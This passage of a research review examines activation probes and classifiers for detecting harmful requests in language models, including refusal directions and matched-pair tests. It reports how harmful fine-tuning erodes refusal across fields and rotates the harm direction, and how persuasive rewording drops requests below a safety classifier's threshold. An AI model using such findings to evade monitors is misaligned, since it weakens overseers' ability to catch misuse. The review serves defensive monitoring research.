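| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful prompts called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Benign prompts called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

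Orgad and colleagues conclude that detection largely survived. Average accuracy across harmful and benign prompts fell from about 98% to 84% on Llama and from 99% to 89% on Qwen. For a monitor, though, the last row matters most. Llama still caught every harmful prompt, but the share of benign prompts it flagged as harmful rose from one in fifty to one in three. These benign prompts were harmless counterparts of the harmful ones, so they are closer to a security analyst's questions than to everyday chat.

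Llama's result could mean that the model had become worse at telling the two groups apart, or that both groups had moved towards "harmful" while their order stayed the same, in which case a higher threshold would fix the problem. A probe's scores could show which explanation is right, but the model gave only yes-or-no answers. Orgad and colleagues did not train a probe, so their result shows that the model could still report harm in words, but not how well a classifier could have read it from the activations.

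They also tried to remove detection. In Llama, they could not do this without damaging the model, as detection, trivia accuracy and coherence all declined together. Recognizing harm in Llama seems to depend on understanding language in general. In Qwen they succeeded, and the model then answered "no" for 99% of harmful prompts when asked whether they were harmful. But it still refused 81% of harmful requests when asked to carry them out. Perhaps the removed weights were needed mainly for saying "yes", and the model still recognized the harm.

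The sets of weights for the four abilities barely overlapped. Their Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either, was below 0.033 for every pair. So different harms share weights for writing harmful answers, but recognizing those answers relies on mostly different weights. The overlap between harms in writing is therefore weak evidence about whether a probe that reads recognition would work across fields.

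### Harmful training that spreads to other fields

Another intervention is to train a model to comply with harmful requests. Two studies found that doing this in one field also substantially weakened the model's safeguards in others. If each field had its own safeguards, the others should have stayed mostly intact.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on a single category from AIR-Bench, a collection of harmful requests sorted by type. They tested each version on the other categories. Average harmful compliance was about 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only slightly higher in the category used for training. The main exception was the model trained on privacy violations. Privacy was also the category furthest from the rest in Maruyama and Pace's measurements of Olmo 3, although the studies used different prompts and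 the match may be a coincidence.

The activations of models trained on different categories were also more similar to one another than to those of the original model. Kabir and Tiganj interpret this as a move towards a shared unsafe state. The similarity might instead reflect what all the training runs had in common, such as the reward for complying.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, tested whether training a model on general harm would affect how it responds to requests for malicious code. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on three sets of 300 harmful examples each, two about cyber misuse and one covering harm in general. All three sets weakened the model's safeguards against malicious code, and the general set weakened them most on all three tests. Across those tests, the model complied with 92–98% of malicious-code requests after training on the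 general set, compared with 8–31% before.

The comparison suggests that harmful training can affect code without mentioning it. It is weaker evidence that general examples teach cyber misuse better than cyber examples do, which would be surprising. It used only one model, and the sets of examples came from different sources and differed in more than subject.

Neither result shows that the model represents harm in different fields similarly. A model with a single refusal mechanism would produce the same pattern even if it represented malware and nerve agents in completely different ways, because once training had weakened that mechanism, the model would comply in every field. Zhao and colleagues' evidence that harm and refusal have separate directions makes this a serious possibility.

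Both studies also found models that recognized requests as harmful but complied anyway. After one kind of harmful training, Kabir and Tiganj's models rated harmful requests as policy violations about as strongly as the original models did. Telling these models to consider safety before answering lowered average harmfulness from 5.0 to 1.0 on Qwen and to 2.7 on Llama. Another kind of training badly damaged the same judgments, so whether a model still recognizes harm depends on the training method.

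Tian and colleagues looked for this recognition by training new probes on three of the altered models, using 300 harmful and 300 benign cyber requests. The probes' AUROC at the late layers was still above 0.97, although these models complied with at least 97% of harmful cyber requests in a separate test. A cyber monitor could therefore still work on a model that no longer refused.

A new monitor might be needed, however, because harmful training turned the harm direction by an average of 54 degrees across five models. If the distance between the harmful and benign averages stayed the same, a probe along the old direction would register only 58% of that distance. On Llama-3.2-3B, where the direction turned by 72 degrees, it would register 31%. The researchers had only 48 examples of each kind for this measurement, but sampling error is unlikely to explain most of the turn. When they trained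 models with a defence against losing refusal, the average turn was 20 degrees. The high AUROC therefore applies to new probes, and Tian and colleagues did not report how the old probes would have performed.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Refusal has more than one form. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues built eleven sets of prompts that a model might decline. Some concerned crime, hate speech or other unsafe content. Others were incomplete, asked for something the model could not do, or treated it as a person with a body. One set contained harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The sets are divided by reason for refusing, not by field of misuse such as biology or cyber.

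Joad and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction for each set from 32 prompts of that kind and 32 benign ones. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of 53 to 66 degrees), and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Most of the directions used the same pool of benign prompts, which tends to make them look more alike than they are. Directions for unsafe content were closer to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

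Steering along these different directions had nearly the same effect. The test set had 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of each. Eleven directions were tested on three models, and 31 of the 33 combinations raised refusal to at least 88% on harmful prompts and at least 85% on benign ones. The two exceptions used the direction for incomplete requests. Accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% in all 33, because correct and wrong refusals increased at about the same rate.

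Directions that make a model refuse nearly everything will have similar refusal counts, but the wording of the refusals differed. Some directions produced moral objections or warnings about illegality, while others produced confusion or reminders that the model was not human.

To see what the directions shared, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. A small core of features recurred across the eleven types of refusal, and many others appeared in only one or a few. This fits the idea of a common signal with additions for each type. But some shared features responded to harm in one dataset and to requests beyond the model's abilities in another. A probe that relied on such a feature could flag a harmless request because the model can't fulfill it.

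Removing directions had less uniform effects than adding them. In 27 of 33 cases, removing the direction for a single harm type reversed fewer than a quarter of the refusals in a mixed set of harmful prompts. Removing one direction computed from all eleven types reversed between 70% and 87% of those refusals.

The algebra from the previous section suggests why pooling helps. Suppose that each of eleven directions has a shared part and a private part, and that any two have a cosine of 0.5. A single direction then has a cosine of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with the shared part. Averaging all eleven leaves the shared part intact while the private parts mostly cancel, and the cosine rises to

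√(0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/11)) ≈ 0.96

Training a general harm probe on several fields should bring it closer to whatever they share than training it on one field would, as Ying and colleagues found for truthfulness. But averaging across fields loses the parts specific to each field, which a probe may need to recognize misuse there.

It is less clear how far one kind of refusal can be removed without affecting the others. Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction made refusals of unsafe content collapse, while models still refused about 30% to 50% of incomplete, impossible and similar requests. Yet in the mixed set, removing the same direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals. These results are hard to reconcile without knowing how much the choice of prompts contributed.

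### From shared machinery to a shared probe

The argument for a general probe starts from the claim that models use some of the same weights to write harmful answers in different fields. If so, those weights should produce a common pattern in the activations, which one probe could learn to detect. Orgad and colleagues' results support the first claim fairly well, at least for broad categories of harm. The later steps are much less certain.

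Weights that a model needs for harmful answers may also be used in harmless ones, so a probe that monitors them might not distinguish the two. Orgad and colleagues excluded weights that mattered a lot for everyday instructions, which makes the remaining ones more specific to harmful answers. Those weights could still be used in legitimate work that resembles misuse and is rare in Alpaca.

One test suggests that altering the components involved in harmful answers also affects how models respond to legitimate questions on a related subject. The test used harmless questions about financial advice, an area in which models also learn to refuse some requests, such as help with insider trading. Llama's refusals rose from 2% to 70% after the change. The two Qwen models still answered almost every question, but they began with an apology in 73% and 46% of cases, having never done so before. A probe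 that reads the same components might also mistake legitimate questions for harmful ones, and how often it did so could vary from one model to another.

The trace may also appear too late for a probe that reads only the user's request, because the weights for writing a harmful answer act while the model is writing it. Such a probe might have to rely on the model's recognition of harm, which uses mostly different weights. A probe that reads the answer as it develops could pick up both signals, but if the model refuses, the probe would have little evidence of the attempt.

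Attacks also may not depend on the shared weights. The altered Llama did no better than the original against one jailbreak at some settings, and further training on a few harmful examples largely restored harmful answers in all three models. Some of those answers copied the form of harmful instructions without useful content, but the models evidently had other ways to produce harmful answers.

Benign scores can be higher in one field than in another, as they were for biology in the toy example, so even finding a trace in every harmful answer would not be enough to set the threshold. None of these intervention experiments measured benign scores separately for each field.

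A more direct test would be to train a probe on cyber requests, prune weights chosen using only harmful biology answers, and measure how the probe's scores change on matched pairs of harmful and legitimate cyber requests. If the harmful scores fell towards the legitimate ones, the probe would depend on something that the two fields share. If both fell equally, its scores would depend on something shared that doesn't separate misuse from legitimate work, and only its threshold would need to change.

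## How general probes do on data they were not trained on

Developers cannot collect examples of every kind of misuse, so a general probe will have to classify harmful requests unlike those in its training set. Researchers simulate this by training a probe on one dataset and testing it on others. Some of these probes catch most unfamiliar harmful prompts, while others flag ordinary instructions more often than attacks. Performance seems to depend heavily on whether the new prompts are worded like the training prompts.

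### A harm direction from 200 prompts

The best results for a single probe come from Llorente-Saguer, who fitted harm directions in twelve models using 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 benign ones from Alpaca. The models came from four families and had between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. Other people had disabled refusal in a third of them. Llorente-Saguer chose a layer for each model using another 50 prompts of each kind, then tested the directions on 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts.

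The best method adjusted the direction to rank as many training pairs correctly as possible. Averaged over the models, it had an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at an FPR of 1%. The mean-difference direction had almost the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught only 70.6%. Disabling refusal barely changed the AUROC. At the same FPR, ShieldGemma, a nine-billion-parameter safety classifier from Google, caught 30.4% of the same prompts, and Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%.

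More than half of the harmful test prompts came from AdvBench, the source of the training prompts. The probe was not trained on HarmBench, JailbreakBench or XSTest. XSTest is a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (370) | 0.992 | 0.998 |
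| HarmBench (200) | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench (100) | 0.962 | 0.975 |

On the two new harmful sets alone, the AUROC works out to about 0.967, which is still high. The TPR on these sets is probably below 79.7%, because AdvBench prompts were easier to rank. It must be at least 55%, which is the rate if the direction caught every AdvBench prompt.

The XSTest column is surprising because these questions are meant to be hard for a harm detector, yet the direction distinguished them from harmful prompts more easily than it did Alpaca's everyday instructions. This may be because XSTest consists mostly of short questions, while AdvBench consists of instructions. Llorente-Saguer mainly used max-pooling, which gives longer prompts more chances to reach a high value. A direction that partly measured form or length would therefore do well here. Even a random direction, with its sign chosen afterwards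 to suit the data, had an average AUROC of about 0.64, so the harmful and benign prompts probably differed in many ways besides harm.

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, make the broader claim that the separation between safe and unsafe text comes from a single direction. They based this on a linear classifier trained at the layer where the two separate best. They checked their method in eight subject areas, including cybersecurity, code, finance and law, but not biology or chemistry. The method could work in all eight areas without producing one classifier that works in all of them, because applying it separately in each could give eight different directions.

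*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) trained small neural networks on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using three safety datasets, each with its own training examples. The F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, was 99% on one dataset and 83% and 84% on the others. This is good evidence that the design works after retraining. But the paper doesn't report how a probe trained on one dataset did on another, so its results don't show whether a single probe would generalize.

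### Probes that learned the form of a prompt

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, got much worse results from a similar design. They trained classifiers on the activations at a prompt's last token, with Alpaca as the benign set and either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful set. On held-out prompts from the same sources, accuracy was at least 98.8%. They then ran the classifiers on HarmBench, AdvBench and Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of each set that the classifiers flagged for three of the seven models.

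| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTails | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTails | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

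In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones.

These figures describe a single threshold, so they constrain AUROC only loosely. A probe with false-positive rate f and true-positive rate t at one threshold can have an AUROC anywhere between t(1 − f) and 1 − f(1 − t). For the first row of the table, with HarmBench as the harmful set, the range is 0.25 to 0.90. Some of these probes might therefore have ranked the prompts fairly well overall, but in most of these tests harmless prompts received a disproportionate share of the highest scores.

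Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the probes' reliance on two shortcuts, phrasing and trigger words. A classifier that only counted words and short word sequences was 84% to 100% accurate on held-out prompts from the training sources, so a probe could do well there without recognizing harm. To test whether the probes relied on phrasing, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased them, the probes flagged at most 17%.

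This test has two weaknesses. GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some of the harmless prompts were closer to nonsense than to real user prompts. Wang and colleagues also give no results for harmful prompts rephrased in the same way, so a probe that flagged no rephrased prompts at all would have done equally well. Simpler evidence that the probes respond to trigger words is that they flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions.

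The wording of the datasets could explain why Llorente-Saguer's results differ so much from those of Wang and colleagues. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca contains mostly instructions. A probe trained on the two could separate them by form alone, and would then classify the instructions in HarmBench and AdvBench as benign. Llorente-Saguer trained and tested on harmful instructions, so a probe that relied partly on form would have lost much less accuracy. The studies also read activations at different tokens, which may have contributed. Shah and colleagues built a detector from 55 probes, also with Alpaca as the benign set, and it too lost accuracy on new data.

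When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was safe, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the HarmBench and AdvBench prompts and nearly all the benign ones. The probes therefore probably failed because their training data let them separate harmful from benign prompts without using the models' knowledge of which prompts are harmful.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) checks for this problem by running harm probes on two collections of harmless text. A perfect harm detector should be unable to tell them apart, so its AUROC should be about 0.5. A middle-layer probe separated harmful from benign prompts in the same benchmark with an AUROC of 0.933, but it also separated the two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.792. An early-layer probe separated the harmless collections (0.866) better than it separated harmful from benign prompts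 (0.643). A developer could run the same check on benign biology, chemistry and cyber requests. A large difference in scores would mean that the three fields need different thresholds.

### Thresholds that fail on new prompts

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) mainly tests whether a probe still works after a model is replaced by a later version, but it also tests probes on new data. The training set was all of XSTest, which includes 200 harmful questions written with the same alarming words as its harmless ones. The probes ran on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Probes trained without some types of XSTest question had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93 on those types. The best text-only classifier had 0.73, so the probes were using more than vocabulary.

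Their advantage shrank on a second benchmark, OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation process judged safe. The probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. Tsatsos also recorded how much of each set the probes flagged at their default threshold, where the estimated probability of harm is one half:

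- 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts
- 29% to 42% of the safe prompts that sound harmful
- 0% to 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions

A developer who measured false alarms only on Alpaca would therefore conclude that these probes rarely flag legitimate requests. Requests from a virologist or a penetration tester are probably more like the second group, where the probes flagged about one in three. Some of those flags may be correct, because the labels come from a moderation process rather than from experts in each field.

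Tsatsos then chose a stricter threshold, at which each probe caught 90% of XSTest's harmful questions. A developer who set a threshold this way would expect to catch about 90% of other harmful prompts too, but the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. Part of this fall may come from overfitting, because each probe had thousands of weights and only 450 training prompts, and so could give those prompts more extreme scores than new ones. If Tsatsos set the threshold on the training prompts, it would have been too high even for new questions from XSTest.

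Classifiers that read text can have the same problem. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that rewording requests lowered the AUROC of Llama Guard 3 by at most 0.03, but the classifier flagged only 11% of the requests it had flagged in plain wording once they were rewritten in persuasive language. The rewording had evidently moved the scores below the threshold without changing their order much.

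AUROC also varies greatly with the test data. Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' detector, had an AUROC of 0.65, not far above guessing, in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* and 0.959 in Llorente-Saguer's comparison. The underlying models may have differed as well as the prompts, but a single score on a mixed benchmark is a poor guide to how a detector will do elsewhere.

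### Uneven coverage of weapons and malware

Figures for separate fields are easier to find for text classifiers. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested 12 systems on harmful prompts in 11 categories. One category was malware and hacking, and another was CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). The table shows the share of prompts in these two categories that each of nine systems detected.

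| System | Type | CBRN | Malware and hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | Specialized | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialized | 0% | 6.7% |
| LangKit | Specialized | 20.0% | 53.3% |
| Lakera | Specialized | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialized | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| NeMo | GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt | 100% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General-purpose model | 100% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | General-purpose model | 100% | 96.7% |
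| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General-purpose model | 100% | 100% |

Some of the specialized systems were much better at malware than at CBRN. The percentages imply about 30 prompts in each category, so Lakera missed 11 CBRN prompts and 3 malware ones. Llama Guard 4 caught only three more malware prompts than CBRN prompts, a difference that could easily be chance. The two systems at the top of the table mostly detect the wording of known jailbreaks, so they were bound to miss harmful questions asked directly.

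The general-purpose models had no such gap. When Mariaccia and colleagues asked them whether each prompt was harmful, the models detected nearly all the harmful prompts in both categories. They were weak on harmful requests for expert advice, of which the six general-purpose models caught between 3% and 30%. A general classifier can therefore cover the most dangerous fields evenly and still miss most harmful requests in another.

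This evidence applies to probes only indirectly. A probe reads the activations of a capable model, but Wang and colleagues' results show that it may miss information the model has. The detection rates are also hard to compare, because each system used its own threshold and the false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 19%. The table treats CBRN as a single category, so it would not show if a system was strong on chemistry but weak on biology.

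### How a pooled score hides a weak field

Most probe studies combine all their harmful prompts and report one AUROC. If every harmful prompt is compared with the same benign set, the combined figure is a weighted average:

AUROC = p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + … + pₙAₙ

where pₖ is the share of harmful prompts that come from field k and Aₖ is the AUROC for that field. Llorente-Saguer's results follow this rule. Weighting the figures for AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench by their numbers of prompts gives the reported total of 0.982.

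Suppose that 80% of the harmful prompts in a test are about cyber misuse, with an AUROC of 0.99, and 20% are about biology, with an AUROC of 0.70. The combined AUROC is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.932

This total looks respectable, although the probe is poor at biology. If biology made up only 5% of the prompts, the total would rise to 0.976. The overall TPR at a shared threshold depends on the mix of prompts in the same way. A probe that detects 85% of cyber misuse and 10% of biological misuse detects 70% overall when 80% of the misuse prompts are cyber and 20% are biological.

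The combined score can be even more misleading when each field has its own benign prompts, because it also compares harmful prompts from one field with benign prompts from another. For example, suppose a probe detects only whether a prompt is about biology, not whether it is harmful, and the test contains 90 harmful and 10 benign biology prompts, and 10 harmful and 90 benign cyber prompts. Within each field the probe gives every prompt the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Across the whole test, 81% of harmful-benign pairs match a harmful biology prompt with a benign cyber prompt, and the probe ranks these correctly. It ranks 1% of pairs the wrong way round and ties on the remaining 18%, which count as half. Its combined AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

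Reporting each field separately avoids both problems. Using equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts in every field would also stop a topic detector from scoring above 0.5, but the overall score would still average a weak field with the strong ones.

### Training on each field and testing on all three

To compare a general probe with domain probes, a researcher could train one probe each on biology, chemistry and cyber misuse, and a fourth on all three pooled. Testing each probe on each field gives a table of twelve results. Each result should be the TPR at a fixed FPR, such as 1%, with the FPR measured on benign requests from the field being tested. The numbers below are invented to show how to read such a table.

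| Trained on | Biology test | Chemistry test | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 80% | 62% | 15% |
| Chemistry | 58% | 78% | 12% |
| Cyber | 10% | 14% | 75% |
| All three | 74% | 73% | 58% |

Given these results, a developer might train one probe for biology and chemistry and another for cyber. Biology and chemistry transfer to each other fairly well, and the pooled probe loses only five or six points on them, compared with 17 on cyber. The bottom row's average, 68%, doesn't show this difference.

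The comparison is only fair if the probes have comparable training data. If each domain probe has 3,000 examples, the pooled probe could have the same total, with 1,000 from each field, which suits a developer who can label only a limited number of examples. It could also have 3,000 from each field, which suits a developer who already has data for all three. The researcher should also test the domain probes together as one system. Three probes that each run at an FPR of 1% could together flag up to 3% of benign traffic, so they would need stricter thresholds to match the pooled probe's number of false alarms.

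Given Wang and colleagues' results, the test prompts should come from different sources than the training prompts. If one language model wrote all the examples from the same template, every cell might look good because the probes had learned the template. The benign prompts should resemble the harmful ones in topic and form. With 300 harmful prompts per field, a TPR of 70% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The researcher could repeat the test with each probe's threshold set on its training field and report both the TPR and the FPR, which would show whether thresholds carry over to other fields.

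Researchers have published tables like this for other concepts, and a single score would hide some of the patterns in them. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), probes for a text's methodology mostly transferred well among three domains, while probes for its numerical content stayed near chance. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found transfer scores from 0.147 to 0.874 between different kinds of deception. A probe that scores well below 0.5 does worse than chance because it tends to rank honest examples above deceptive ones.

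The deception results also changed with model size. A probe trained on one kind of deception scored 0.854 on another kind in a model with four billion parameters, but only 0.222 in one with 27 billion. Each probe used the layer that suited its own training data, but retraining at the layer that suited the new task did not improve the low scores. A harm matrix measured on a small model might therefore not hold for a larger one, and Llorente-Saguer's main results all come from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

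As of October 2026, no published study appears to report such a matrix for biology, chemistry and cyber misuse. The nearest result is from Martin and Roger, whose classifier began to flag chemical harm after training on cyber harm. They measured this as a rise in the classifier's confidence and did not report how many harmful chemistry requests it caught at a fixed FPR. The same rise would appear if the classifier simply scored all chemistry requests higher, including harmless ones. The classifier's prompt asked only about cyber attacks, and further training on general instructions largely reversed the effect by making the classifier follow that prompt more closely. This remedy would not apply to a probe, which has no prompt to follow.

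Martin and Roger also trained a classifier on chemical harm, but they tested its transfer on transcripts of AI agents taking actions nobody had requested, not on cyber misuse. Their two datasets would be large enough to train probes for both fields and fill four of the nine single-field cells.

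## Telling misuse from legitimate work on the same topic

A general harm probe can do well on mixed data just by recognizing dangerous topics. But biologists and security engineers ask about those topics every day. An engineer analyzing a malicious program after a break-in uses much the same vocabulary as someone adapting that program for an attack. A useful probe has to score the attacker above a threshold and the engineer below it in nearly every case. If only domain probes could do this, developers would have a strong reason to train one for each field.

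### A general direction on 450 matched pairs

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested general probes on 450 matched pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand. Schwarz counted a request as harmful if fulfilling it would materially help someone do harm. Dangerous vocabulary alone was not enough, and Schwarz considered permission only if the request mentioned it. The pairs form four sets of 70, 120, 217 and 43 pairs. The main test was the set of 70, which is spread evenly over ten categories of request.

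The probes used a mean-difference direction on max-pooled activations, as in Llorente-Saguer's study. Schwarz fitted each direction on 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts, then used another 100 of each to choose a layer and a threshold. Schwarz set the threshold so that about 95% of the harmful prompts in this second set scored above it, and kept the direction and threshold fixed for every later test. The five models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and other people had disabled refusal in two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

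The table compares the probes' AUROC on held-out AdvBench prompts and XSTest's harmless questions with their results on the 70 pairs.

| Model | AUROC, AdvBench and XSTest | AUROC, 70 pairs | Harmful requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% |
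| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% |

The results were similar on the other three sets, where the probes caught 84% to 100% of harmful requests and flagged 47% to 100% of legitimate ones.

A developer could not have seen this problem from the XSTest results, where the probes flagged at most 3 of the 250 harmless questions at the same thresholds. Most of those questions only sound dangerous, while the legitimate requests in the pairs are about dangerous things.

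Prompt length may also have contributed to the false alarms. The requests in the main set had 20 to 38 words, most XSTest questions are shorter, and max-pooling can shift scores as prompts get longer. But length probably doesn't explain the drop in AUROC on the pairs, because the harmful and legitimate requests had the same range of lengths.

### Why ranking each pair correctly is not enough

The probes did much better at comparing the two requests within a pair, scoring the harmful one higher in 58 of the 70 pairs on Llama and 65 on Qwen2.5-32B. An invented example with four pairs shows how probes can rank the requests within pairs correctly even when no single threshold separates all the harmful requests from the legitimate ones.

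| Topic | Harmful request | Legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | 3 | 2 |
| Phishing | 5 | 4 |
| Ransomware | 7 | 6 |
| Nerve agents | 9 | 8 |

The probe scores the harmful request above the legitimate one in all four pairs, but misuse adds only one point, while changing the topic moves the score by up to six. A threshold of 2.5 catches every harmful request but also flags three of the four legitimate ones. A threshold of 8.5 flags no legitimate requests but catches only the harmful request about nerve agents. No threshold brings the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate below 37.5%. Across all 16 combinations of a harmful and a legitimate request, the probe ranks only 10 correctly, so its AUROC is 0.625.

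The gap between pair ranking and AUROC gives a rough estimate of how much a real probe's score depends on what the two requests in a pair have in common. Let d be the average difference between the harmful and legitimate scores, σₛ² the variance from whatever the pair shares, such as topic, and σᵤ² the variance particular to each request. If all of these follow normal distributions, then

pair ranking = Φ( d / √(2σᵤ²) )

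AUROC = Φ( d / √(2σₛ² + 2σᵤ²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For Llama, the figures of 0.829 and 0.701 imply that the shared part makes up about 69% of the variance among requests with the same label. For Qwen2.5-32B it is about 46%.

Choosing a new threshold reduced the problem, but the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate (FPR) was still 23% to 33%, depending on the model. Schwarz set thresholds on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating until every pair had been tested. A production system would need far fewer false alarms, and 70 legitimate requests are too few to measure an FPR of 1%. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, an AUROC of 0.70 would mean catching about 6% of misuse at that FPR, and an AUROC of 0.86 about 21%.

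A separate threshold for each category of request would not have helped much either. Schwarz randomly re-paired the harmful and legitimate requests within each of the ten categories and measured how often the harmful one scored higher. Averaged over many shuffles, this is the AUROC within a category. It was between 0.71 and 0.88, at most 0.043 above the AUROC across all the pairs. These categories may not correspond to fields such as biology and cyber, but a developer still can't count on fixing a general probe by giving each field its own threshold.

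### Other classifiers trained on the same prompts

The mean-difference method ignores how widely examples scatter, so some of the failure might be due to the method. Schwarz trained three other kinds of classifier on the same activations: logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and a small neural network. These classifiers used the same rule for setting the threshold, but they missed many harmful requests instead of flagging too many legitimate ones. Across all 15 combinations of classifier and model, they flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests in the main set but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. The same classifiers had caught at least 92% of held-out AdvBench prompts.

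Logistic regression ranked the requests better than the mean-difference direction on every model, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.89. With a new threshold chosen on the pairs, its average error was 16% to 19% on four of the models and 30% on Llama. Logistic regression therefore recovers some of the distinction from the same 200 prompts, but not enough for a system that blocks users on its own.

Scores fell even more for classifiers that read only the text of a request. Two of them, based on counts of words and of short character sequences, had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on AdvBench and XSTest, but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the main set of pairs, which is close to guessing. A near-perfect score on AdvBench and XSTest therefore doesn't require any understanding of harm, as Wang and colleagues also found with other datasets. The activation probes still did better than the text classifiers on the pairs,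 so they had learned more than these word patterns.

Schwarz also trained new classifiers on the pairs themselves, using activations from three of the models and keeping the two requests in each pair together when splitting the data. On held-out pairs, the AUROC was 0.980 to 0.995 and the average error was 4% to 11%. Without further training, the classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on the sets of 120 and 217 pairs. This suggests that the activations contain the information needed to tell misuse from legitimate work, and that the general direction does not capture it.

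But text-only classifiers trained on the pairs also separated harmful from legitimate requests well, with AUROCs of 0.908 to 0.955 on the main set. Combining them with the activation scores brought no measurable improvement. The wording of the harmful requests must differ in some consistent way from that of the legitimate ones. A classifier that learned those differences might do worse on requests from real users, which don't come in matched pairs.

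Asking a model directly gives separate evidence that it can tell misuse from legitimate work. Schwarz asked Qwen2.5-32B which request in each pair would be more harmful if fulfilled, using 151 of the pairs from the smaller sets. The model chose correctly for 144 pairs regardless of which request came first, while the general direction ranked 132 correctly. However, comparing two requests is easier than judging one alone, as a monitor must.

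### How far the pairs resemble real traffic

The study's main weakness is that one person selected and labelled all the pairs, and no second person checked the labels. Schwarz had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, label each request without seeing the original labels, and its labels matched the originals for 94% of requests. Leaving out the pairs with contradictory labels changed AUROC by at most 0.023. The model also assessed how well the pairs were matched, and judged that the two requests had the same topic in 93% of pairs but the same form in only 72%.

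The requests are synthetic, in English and one message long. Real conversations have more context, which could make intent clearer or give an attacker more room to hide it. The pairs also can't show how often a probe would raise false alarms in deployment, because nobody knows what share of ordinary traffic resembles the legitimate half of a pair. A service for software engineers would presumably receive more such requests than a general chatbot.

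Schwarz uses the name "entanglement wall" only for probes that meet criteria fixed in advance. The probe has to rank the original data well, lose more than 0.10 of AUROC on the pairs and still rank more than half of them correctly. Its average error has to stay above 20% even with new thresholds, and it has to miss or wrongly flag too many requests at the original threshold. Each condition has to hold with 95% confidence. Three of the five probes met them all. The probes for the two Qwen models did not, because the confidence interval for their average error reached down to 17%, and the larger model's loss of AUROC might have been as small as 0.086. These two probes were still unusable at the original thresholds, where they flagged 69% and 81% of the legitimate requests.

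### Whether better training data would rescue a general probe

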